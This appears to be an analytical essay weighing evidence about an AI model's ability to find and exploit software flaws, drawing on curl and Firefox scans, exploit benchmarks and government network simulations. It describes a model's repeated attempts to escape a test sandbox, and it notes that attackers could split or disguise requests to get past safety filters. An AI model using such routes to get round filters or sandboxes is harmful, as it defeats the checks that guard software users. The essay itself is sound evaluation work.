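Because Mozilla ran the model, it could also see the model's failures. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla had locked those templates. In the harness's logs, Mozilla could see that the model had tried this route many times without success.

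### One low-severity flaw in curl

Stenberg had much less control over his test. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The foundation's security project, Alpha-Omega, contacted Stenberg, who signed a contract and then waited for weeks. Before he had seen any results from Mythos, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that every new AI analyser so far had turned up dozens or even hundreds of issues in curl, though rarely vulnerabilities.

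Stenberg eventually accepted an offer from someone who already had access to the model and would run the scan for him. He has not named this person. He thought it hardly mattered who ran the model, since he would not have had time to try many prompts anyway.

The scan began on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg later published the full log under his username, bagder (2026), as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*. It opens with a warning that curl is one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind and that flaws in its most used parts are unlikely. The plan was therefore to focus on neglected areas, such as recent changes, obscure protocols and error-handling code.

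In the first phase, the model read about 64,000 lines one by one, searched the rest for suspicious patterns, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In the second, it sorted curl's 188 published vulnerabilities into classes and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere, which led to three findings. In the third, it extended the methods that had worked and ran some experiments, which led to two more.

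The report listed all five as "confirmed security vulnerabilities". To count as confirmed, a finding had to pass several checks. For instance, the dangerous value had to come from outside the program, and no earlier safeguard could already have stopped it. The scan itself applied these checks, and Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing.

He and his colleagues spent several hours on the list. They rejected three findings because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings, and they decided a fourth was an ordinary bug. That left one vulnerability, which they rated low severity.

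The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg praised the explanations and found barely any false positives among these bugs. So the scan described the code's behaviour accurately but was much less accurate at identifying which behaviour curl's team considers a security problem.

Stenberg concluded that the "big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that "this setup" found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. He said Mythos might be a little better, but not enough to make a significant difference. He added that curl was only one codebase and that the model might do much better on others.

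Despite his doubts about Mythos, he wrote in the same post that AI tools in general are significantly better than any traditional code analyser. They can detect when code contradicts its own comments or a protocol's specification, and they can check configurations that the team cannot run. Three of them, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He expected any project that had not yet used such tools to find a huge number of flaws with Mythos or one of its rivals.

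### Was there anything left to find?

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that security professionals disagreed about what the curl result meant. Some argued that curl was so well tested that even an excellent model would find little. Others thought Mythos was unlikely to have found the only remaining vulnerability, and took the result as a sign that Anthropic had overstated its claims. Erik Cabetas of the security firm Include Security said that several organisations with access to Mythos had told him of results similar to curl's. He did not name the organisations, so nobody can check his account.

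Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, but others remained. With its next release, on 24 June, the project published 18 vulnerabilities at once, a record. Stenberg lists 4 as medium severity and 14 as low. Most of them were probably already in the code when Mythos scanned it. One had been there for more than 25 years, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

Mythos Preview's defenders still have a point, since none of the 18 curl vulnerabilities was rated above medium severity and finding them took many people and tools. AISLE found six. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* quotes AISLE's own tally, in which researchers using Anthropic's models found one.

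On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's tool showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Six became CVEs in the 2 September release, all rated low severity, as Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

Fort works for AISLE, which sells this service, and would have had little reason to publish an unfavorable result. But curl's team decided which reports were valid, and Stenberg had published the zero result before AISLE's results came in. In *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), he linked to Fort's article and noted that most of the reports not yet assessed had also come from AISLE.

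This result is stronger because AISLE scanned after Mythos. The first tool to examine a program usually has an advantage because it finds the easy bugs, but AISLE still found six vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed. The result doesn't show that Anthropic's model is weaker than whatever model AISLE uses. AISLE describes its system as able to work with different models, and Fort takes the episode as evidence that the system around a model matters more than the model. Neither he nor Stenberg describes how Mythos was set up that month.

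### The scan of November 2026

In late October, the curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service. On 5 November, curl received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one medium and the rest low. It listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet assessed when Stenberg published the results on 18 November.

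| The curl team's assessment | Findings | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five vulnerabilities include the one the scanner had rated medium. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic does not disclose which model the service uses, so these figures reflect the service's performance but may not reflect that of a Mythos model.

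Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% identified a real vulnerability. A laboratory that counts bugs and a vendor that counts vulnerabilities could therefore publish very different success rates, both accurate, and readers would be unlikely to realize that they described the same email. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

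He also complained that although some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, people more often had to work out the repair themselves. Many of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

The November result also makes it less likely that the May result was the limit of what Anthropic's tools could find in curl. Stenberg and his colleagues announced about 50 vulnerabilities between June and October, so the November scan searched cleaner code, and by a stricter standard. It still found five times as many vulnerabilities as the May scan. A newer model or a more thorough search could explain the increase.

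### Why the verdicts differ

The table sets out the main differences between the four scans.

| | Firefox, early 2026 | Firefox, spring 2026 | curl, May 2026 | curl, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Early Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Undisclosed |
| Who ran it | Anthropic | Mozilla | An unnamed person with access | Anthropic |
| Duration | Two weeks | Unpublished | Five days at most | Unpublished |
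| Harness | Anthropic's, with automatic checks | Mozilla's, built for Firefox | A person directing several copies of the model | Anthropic's scanning service |
| Earlier AI scans | Small experiments | Opus 4.6 and other models | Mainly three tools over 8 to 10 months | Many, including Mythos |
| Who judged the findings | Mozilla | Mozilla | The curl team | The curl team |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 | 1 | 5 |

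Mozilla and Stenberg disagree partly because Mozilla compared Mythos Preview with the best human researchers, while Stenberg compared it with the AI tools he already had. The model could be as good as an elite researcher and still add little for a project that had been using strong AI tools for most of a year. Both also saw similar limits in what AI had found. Stenberg had never seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of familiar kinds, and Mozilla had seen nothing that a skilled human could not have found.

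Mozilla and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, disagree about how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessors. Mozilla found that a better model improved its whole system, including how well it found bugs, built test cases and explained the bugs' consequences. Stenberg saw no comparable improvement over earlier models.

Firefox has far more code than curl and a steady supply of security bugs, which explains much of the difference in numbers. At Firefox's 2025 rate, the 271 bugs were 9 to 14 months' worth. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in nearly 30 years, or about six a year, so its one finding was about two months' worth. By this measure the Firefox result was five to seven times larger than curl's, a much smaller gap than 271 to 1. The calculation is rough, because one more confirmed finding would have doubled curl's result.

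Differences in how the teams count vulnerabilities explain less of the gap between their results. Curl is stricter than Mozilla about what it calls a vulnerability, and its maintainers rejected four of the five findings. But the result would have been modest even if they had accepted everything, because there were only five findings, and the scan's report rated none of them above medium and treated two as parts of a single repair.

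How people used the model probably matters a great deal. Mozilla's engineers adjusted their harness over many rounds and ran it on many machines at once. One person directed the curl scan, which may have taken less than a day, since the log begins on 6 May, the day Stenberg says the report arrived. William Kiely, a reader of Stenberg's blog, suggested in a comment that Mythos might have found more with more or better prompting. The log records three phases and test programs built to confirm some of the findings, so the scan was more than a single prompt, but it was still a much smaller effort than Mozilla's. Stenberg's view that it hardly mattered who ran the scan makes sense for a maintainer who wants a list of bugs to fix, but it is less convincing for judging what the model can do.

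Earlier scanning must also have had some effect. Both projects had been through years of fuzzing and expert review, but several AI tools had been examining curl's code for much longer than Firefox's. Earlier scanning cannot be the whole explanation, though, given the vulnerabilities that others found in June and August.

These two cases don't show how much each factor contributed, because all the factors differed between Firefox and curl. Firefox had the larger codebase, the better harness, probably the longer search and the shorter history of AI scanning. Each of these would raise the number of finds, even if Mythos Preview were only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

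Isolating the model's contribution would require running an old and a new model on the same version of a program, with the same harness and budget. The flaws would also have to be unpublished, because otherwise the newer model's training data might include them. When another reader asked about running Mythos on an older version of curl, Stenberg replied that he would leave such comparisons to someone else because he mostly cared about improving curl. Mozilla is better equipped for the experiment because its harness accepts either model, but it has published only the totals from its ordinary work.

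## How much can confirmed bugs show about a model's ability?

The number of bugs a vendor confirms depends on the model's ability, but also on how many flaws the program had and how hard somebody searched it. Suppose a model finds half the vulnerabilities in any program. It finds 250 in a neglected program with 500, and 2 in a carefully maintained one with 4. Even though both vendors judge every report correctly, one confirms 125 times as many bugs as the other. Neither vendor can calculate the fraction found, which is the measure of ability here, because neither knows how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

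Counts of confirmed bugs leave out the effort behind them, but people compare them anyway. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) treats AISLE's six of the 18 curl vulnerabilities published in June as a sign that other tools already rival Mythos. AISLE (2026) adds that the next most successful AI company found three. Researchers using Anthropic's models found one, which could have taken them weeks or one evening. AISLE also already knew the code, having made 29 valid findings in curl in autumn 2025.

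A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. When Mythos and OpenAI's tool found nothing in curl in August, Stenberg knew of only three vulnerabilities awaiting the next release. Nine days later, Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0* announced ten, and Stenberg had 22 more ready for October. The zero counts reflected the limits of the tools, as people had set them up that month, more than the state of the code.

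### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two searches of the same program can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Say that one tool finds 40 vulnerabilities. A second tool searches the same code separately and finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first tool's list. If the searches are independent, the second tool's 30 finds are a fair sample on which to test the first tool. The first tool found 12 of those 30, or 40%, so it probably found about 40% of all the vulnerabilities. Its 40 finds would then be 40% of a total of 100. The general formula is:

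estimated total = first count × second count ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The second tool found about 30% of the total. Together they found 58 different vulnerabilities, which leaves about 42 that neither found. The estimate is sensitive to chance because the overlap is small. An overlap of 8 would have put the total at 150, and an overlap of 16 would have put it at 75.

A worse problem is that the tools may not be independent. Suppose the program really has 200 vulnerabilities, 50 easy and 150 hard, and neither tool can find the hard ones. The first tool finds 40 of the easy ones and the second finds 30. If chance alone decides which easy ones each tool finds, they will share about 24. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number of easy vulnerabilities alone. The first tool therefore seems to have found 80% of the total when it found only 20%.

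Language models probably tend to find the same bugs, since they learn from much of the same public code and many of the same old security advisories. When two of them search a program, it is safer to treat the estimated total number of bugs as a minimum and each model's estimated share as a maximum. But if one tool is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding logic flaws, they will find few of the same bugs and the estimated total will be too high.

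This calculation can't be done with the curl scans, because the maintainers fix vulnerabilities as they learn of them. When AISLE searched in August, it could not find a flaw that Mythos had found in May and the maintainers had since fixed. For the calculation to work, both tools would have to search the same version of the code.

Vendors do have some of the necessary data, though. Whenever maintainers close a report as a duplicate, they learn that two people found the same flaw, often before anyone outside knows about it. Garrity described one such case on the podcast Open Source Security, a vulnerability that Anthropic disclosed with Glasswing but that AISLE had reported earlier and supplied a patch for. One case is far too few for an estimate, but a project that recorded which tool produced each duplicate report could publish the overlaps with little extra work.

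### Better models or more spending?

An overlap estimate would show what share of the flaws a model found, but showing progress also requires comparing the model with earlier ones. In the largest public count, by Epoch AI, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organisations reached about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline in May.

The rise began when Mythos Preview arrived, but a great deal of funding for AI searches also became available then. Anthropic offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of searching, a vendor that spends $3,600 instead of $1,000 can find 3.6 times as many with the same model. In practice, the budget would have to grow by more than 3.6 times, because the easy flaws run out. Budgets may well have grown that much at companies that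 had barely used AI to search their code before. Some of April's CVEs probably came from searches that began before the announcement, since vendors need time to fix and disclose a flaw.

Epoch AI found other evidence on both sides. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was including OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. Amazon's cloud division said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. On the other side, Epoch AI took the curl scan as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. It concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better severity ratings, which would still save maintainers a lot of time.

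Firefox offers a slightly better comparison, because Mozilla used its harness with an older model first. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, concludes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the harness and the new model were both large factors, based on the two jumps in Firefox's monthly fixes. That is probably right, but nobody outside Mozilla can say how large each factor was without knowing what Mozilla spent on the searches each month.

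### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE has argued since April that the model matters less than Anthropic implied. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and although one small open model identified the whole chain of errors, another classified the code as robust.

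Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since AISLE sells a system and not a model. But he published the full transcripts and reported results that weakened his case. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists well-known commentators who cited the test, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The essay objects that the small models received very detailed context. In the FreeBSD test, for instance, Fort told them that the crucial length value came from a network packet, which an attacker can control.

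A follow-up test shows why recognising a flaw in an excerpt is much easier than finding it in a large program. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18.

A warning from these models therefore carried little information, because it was only 1.5 times as likely on flawed code as on repaired code. Suppose a program had 1,000 functions, one of them flawed. If the models flagged sound functions as often as they flagged repaired ones, about two-thirds of the time, they would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones. The real rate would probably be lower, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the flawed one and most code does not.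 But even a rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms for one vulnerability.

Fort's second test is closer to a real search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model, asks it for possible memory errors, and then has a model review each suspicion several times. He ran six models on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Three of them had also been in the earlier test.

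| Fort's test | Runs that flagged the flawed code | Runs that flagged the same flaw in repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One function, with context | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Whole file, with automated review | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

The models missed the flaw more often when checking the whole file, but their warnings were far more informative because they were about 13 times as likely to appear on the flawed version as on the repaired one. This supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal. The table leaves out any false alarms about other parts of the file.

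Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of suspected bugs survived the automated review. His team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. They reported several bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time he published. The total cost of all the scans and tests was under $100 in model fees.

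So cheap models can find real bugs in a large program without anyone pointing to the right function, but that doesn't make them equal to Mythos Preview. Fort does not report whether the showcased FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 suspicions his team examined. He also expects his scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system found.

The six bugs AISLE found in curl in August are not evidence of what small models can do, because AISLE's full system found them and Fort doesn't name any of the models in it. Fort also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, as seeing AISLE do better than the other tools on Linux too.

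AISLE has also compared itself with Anthropic's Mythos by counting public CVE credits, though it acknowledges that both companies may have findings that are still secret. This is a major limitation because the count favours whichever company publishes sooner, and Anthropic had published very few of its findings.

### From a flaw to an attack

Fort's tests point to a larger difference between models in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The FreeBSD flaw lets an attacker write only about 304 bytes at a time. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none of them suggested this. Some suggested plausible-looking alternatives, which he did not test. He accepts that Mythos-class models are ahead in this kind of engineering.

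A vendor's confirmation can miss this difference, as two flaws in PHP showed in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Researchers had found bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the issue. Then a team at Calif, a security company, built working exploits with the help of AI.

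In 2024, the people who knew about the bugs recognized that they were real but underestimated how serious they were. Vendors' severity ratings depend on what they think an attacker can do, and a stronger model can make those assumptions out of date. Mozilla guards against this mistake by assuming that most memory errors are exploitable. The PHP case also shows why an exploit is better evidence of ability than a bug report, since people had already found the bugs and the hard part was making an attack work.

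### From an attack to damage

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, released fixes on 21 October after months of quietly getting them to the largest web hosts. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server, and many people expected a wave of break-ins. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) counts 1,187 internet addresses that had made attempts by 25 October. But on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attempts (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

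By 26 October there was proof that an attack could succeed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had configured to make the attack easier. The security firm Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary installations. There were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and no sign of mass exploitation. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm the connection.

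Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another security firm, told SC Media UK that many attempts, a working exploit on one server and successful mass exploitation "are three different things". A skilled researcher with a good model can produce the exploit, but the damage depends on how many attackers have a similar one and how quickly website owners install the fix. Whittaker attributes the quiet first week to both the early distribution of fixes and the difficulty of the exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

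An easier flaw can do more harm than a harder one. WordPress, a system for building websites, published a security fix on 17 July 2026. Attackers studied the fix, began probing for unrepaired sites the next morning and reached mass exploitation within 48 hours, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026). Judging ability by harm would rank whoever found the WordPress flaw above the team that managed to exploit PHP, and that ranking is probably wrong.

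Totals for the whole industry have the same weakness. Garrity told Open Source Security that the number of CVEs rose by about 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited rose by 5 to 10%. He takes this as evidence that the alarm about AI is excessive. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI had not yet caused a wave of new attacks, but he acknowledges that they do not track the same group of vulnerabilities. Attackers may exploit some of the new ones later, and much of the increase may consist of flaws in obscure products, since WordPress add-ons alone accounted for thousands of CVEs. Neither possibility depends much on what the best model can exploit.

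In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later wrote that he regretted the line, because a model might find major flaws in every operating system and still be unable to combine enough of them to break in.

### An experiment a vendor could run

A vendor with its own harness could separate the model's contribution from other factors. It would freeze a recent version of its program and have several models search it, such as Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, a rival laboratory's model and a small open one. Because every model would search the same code, the unknown number of flaws would no longer distort the comparison. The vendor could keep repairing its main code during the test.

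The models should have equal budgets, measured in either money or tokens. Fort guesses that one of the small models costs about 600 times less per token than Mythos Preview. If so, the small model could read each file hundreds of times with equal money, an advantage it wouldn't have with equal tokens. Both tests are worth running, because equal spending is better for a vendor deciding what to buy and equal tokens are better for judging a claim about the model itself.

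The harness is harder to make fair. Mozilla developed its own while using Opus 4.6, so it may suit Anthropic's models best. To correct for this, engineers could spend the same number of days adjusting the prompts for each model on a program that isn't part of the test, and then make no further changes.

Next, the maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Models can be recognised by their writing styles even when their names are removed, so someone outside the team should put every report into a common format and shuffle them. This person could add some false reports about sound code to see how often the maintainers accept one. The same person should also list the duplicate reports, because the overlap between models can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities they all missed.

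Comparing two models by the bugs they find requires a program with many flaws. If one model finds 12 vulnerabilities and another finds 8, that is very little evidence that the first is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. If they find 120 and 80, equally good models would differ by that much less than once in a hundred tries. (Both calculations assume 20 or 200 finds in total, each equally likely to come from either model.) Firefox could therefore support a clear comparison, but curl probably has too few flaws.

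Finding flaws and exploiting them should be tested in separate rounds. In the second round, every model would receive the same confirmed vulnerabilities and try to build attacks against a normal installation with its defences on. Two models might tie in the first round and differ greatly in the second, as Fort's FreeBSD results suggest.

The main burden is the maintainers' time. At half an hour per report, judging 100 reports from each of four models would take one engineer 200 hours, or about five weeks. The vendor could reduce this by judging a random sample of each model's reports. It would also need the laboratory's permission to include a restricted model.

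Fort's test of six models on the FreeBSD file is the closest thing to this experiment so far. He used the same scanner and code for all six, but tested them on one known flaw, ran each model only three times and did not include Mythos Preview. A vendor's experiment would also be limited, because the best model for one program may not be the best for another. In Fort's first test, one model rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but then called the flawed OpenBSD code robust.

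## What can general auditors see that software vendors cannot?

A vendor that tries a new model on its own code may not learn how much better the model is than the last one. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on its systems and called it a real step forward, but found that it was too different a kind of tool to compare easily and fairly with earlier models. General auditors can make that comparison because they give every model the same task and limits. They can also see how far a model gets after it has found a flaw, which bug reports seldom show.

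### From a crash to a takeover

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on the same 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model received a description and the code change that fixed it, then had 300 turns to build an exploit. Each turn consisted of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's usual defences stayed on, including a sandbox that isolates the memory where a page's JavaScript objects are stored.

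A program scored each exploit by testing what it could do, so the scores did not depend on anyone's opinion. The table counts the flaws on which three of the models reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
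| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A good bug report contains a test case that triggers the flaw, but triggering the flaw is only the second stage. A maintainer who compared the models' test cases would think GPT-5.5 was about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. The models differ much more in how well they escape the sandbox, the ability that worried Anthropic most. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's coding tool instead of the standard harness.

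All 41 flaws were public, so the models may have read about them in training. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out, but their scoring program changed the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit with copied addresses would fail. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about that technique, so simple recall probably doesn't explain it.

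The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of software, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other projects. For each flaw, models were given an input that triggers it and two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. With the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

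Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The defences stopped most of the attacks but widened Mythos Preview's relative lead. But GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12 without the defences and 8 to 3 with them.

Mythos Preview's score of 157 out of 898 looks low partly because some of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of them probably allow an attacker to run code. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those. Also, when Anthropic gave it six hours, it was still finding new exploits after the first two.

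Both benchmarks are good evidence that the model needs little human help, since nobody guides it during an attempt. Lee and Brumley tried automatic reminders, such as a warning that turns were running out. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with the reminders and 18 without them.

### Who ran the tests?

University researchers led the work on both benchmarks, but Anthropic supported them and ran Mythos Preview itself. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley, however, say that they alone conducted all the experiments and that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements, though they acknowledge free usage credits from the company.

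These statements are hard to reconcile. The result is probably sound anyway, because a program did the scoring and the researchers could check the transcripts. But outsiders can't check them, since the public collection covers only publicly available models. Repeating the test would also be expensive. The AI news site The Decoder puts the cost of one full run of Mythos Preview at about $36,428.

ExploitGym has a similar problem. Its co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the academic researchers designed it. Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Extra instructions could have helped Mythos Preview, but neither account shows by how much.

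The judging differed too. An attempt counted only if the model exploited the intended flaw. For most models, AI judges from both OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether it had, and people settled disagreements. For the runs Anthropic conducted, Claude was the only judge.

This probably made little difference. Claude made two mistakes on the 58 attempts that experts also assessed, both times accepting an attack that used another flaw. Experts found 28 such attacks in the sample, so Claude wrongly accepted about 7% of them. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be invalid, and the model would still be well ahead of GPT-5.5.

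The table compares Anthropic's part in the main outside tests, including three that the following pages describe.

| Test | Who ran Mythos Preview | Anthropic's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI, a UK government body | Early access |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic, by its own account | Access and usage credits |
| ExploitGym | Anthropic | Access, comments on the design and two co-authors |
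| XBOW's private test | XBOW | An invitation and early access |
| Epoch AI's index | Nobody, since it combines existing scores | Some of the scores |

Anthropic controlled access in every case where somebody ran the model, even for AISI, which the British government pays for.

### Judgement and cost

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which software attacks a customer's website to find its weaknesses. According to *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), Anthropic invited the company to try the model before announcing it. A team of ten tested it, partly on open-source web applications frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. The model had 80 actions to find the vulnerability and show that it could be exploited.

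XBOW's system missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. This test comes closer than the two benchmarks to measuring discovery, since the model had to find the weakness as well as exploit it. But the test is private, so nobody else can repeat it, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details with the company.

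Ziegler was less impressed by Mythos Preview's judgement. The model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, as curl's maintainers also found, and it could be too literal. When XBOW asked several models whether scripts were safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6, an older model, 81.2%. Mythos Preview often applied the rules literally where Opus 4.6 had applied them according to their purpose.

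XBOW has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. Ziegler argues that a model needs a system like XBOW's to reach its potential, and invites readers to ask for a demonstration. He does not say whether Anthropic paid for the work. Still, several of his findings are unflattering to Anthropic, so the review does not seem to have been slanted in the company's favour.

One of those findings is that, at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's tests. Ziegler thinks that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer is often the better choice. On ExploitBench, by contrast, Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have got the other models past the sandbox, even though an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, four times as much as one by GPT-5.5. The other models often stopped making progress well before they ran out of turns.

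Both results could be right. A buyer can make up for a weaker model by running it repeatedly if each attempt has a fair chance of success, as on XBOW's websites. Repetition helps much less if the model can't do one of the necessary steps. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models is therefore better supported than any claim that it is cheaper, especially for ordinary vulnerabilities.

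### Refusals and safeguards

A vendor sees the reports a model produces, but not the requests it refuses. Auditors can test both, which helps them judge how dangerous the model would be in attackers' hands, because an attacker normally gets the public version, with its safety filters on.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through special access programmes that turn off such filters. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 of the tasks because of its training. They then ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, and all its attempts failed. The filters blocked 88.2% of them before the model used any tools, and the rest never got beyond preliminary exploration.

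So a model's maximum ability can be very different from what the public version will do. But Wang and colleagues used their ordinary prompts in this test, and a real attacker would disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would resist someone trying to get round them.

Wang and colleagues' tests also produced some evidence about discovery. On 226 tasks, Mythos Preview obtained the secret that marks a successful attack, but on 69 of these it used a different flaw from the intended one. Sometimes it found a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes it may have already known about an old one. The researchers left these 69 attacks out of the main score to compare models on the same flaws.

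### Undefended networks

AISI's simulations test more of an attack than the benchmarks do. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an industrial control system.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further into training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

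Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between 6 and 3 successes. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more plausible, because no other model had completed Cooling Tower.

Neither network had defenders, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to add monitoring and active defenders to its tests. A vendor or its customers may know more about how real installations behave under attack, but they would not want to test a dangerous exploit on a system that people depend on.

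### Tests that became too easy

A test can no longer rank the best models once they all get nearly full marks. AISI rates a separate set of hacking tasks by how long each would take a human expert, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

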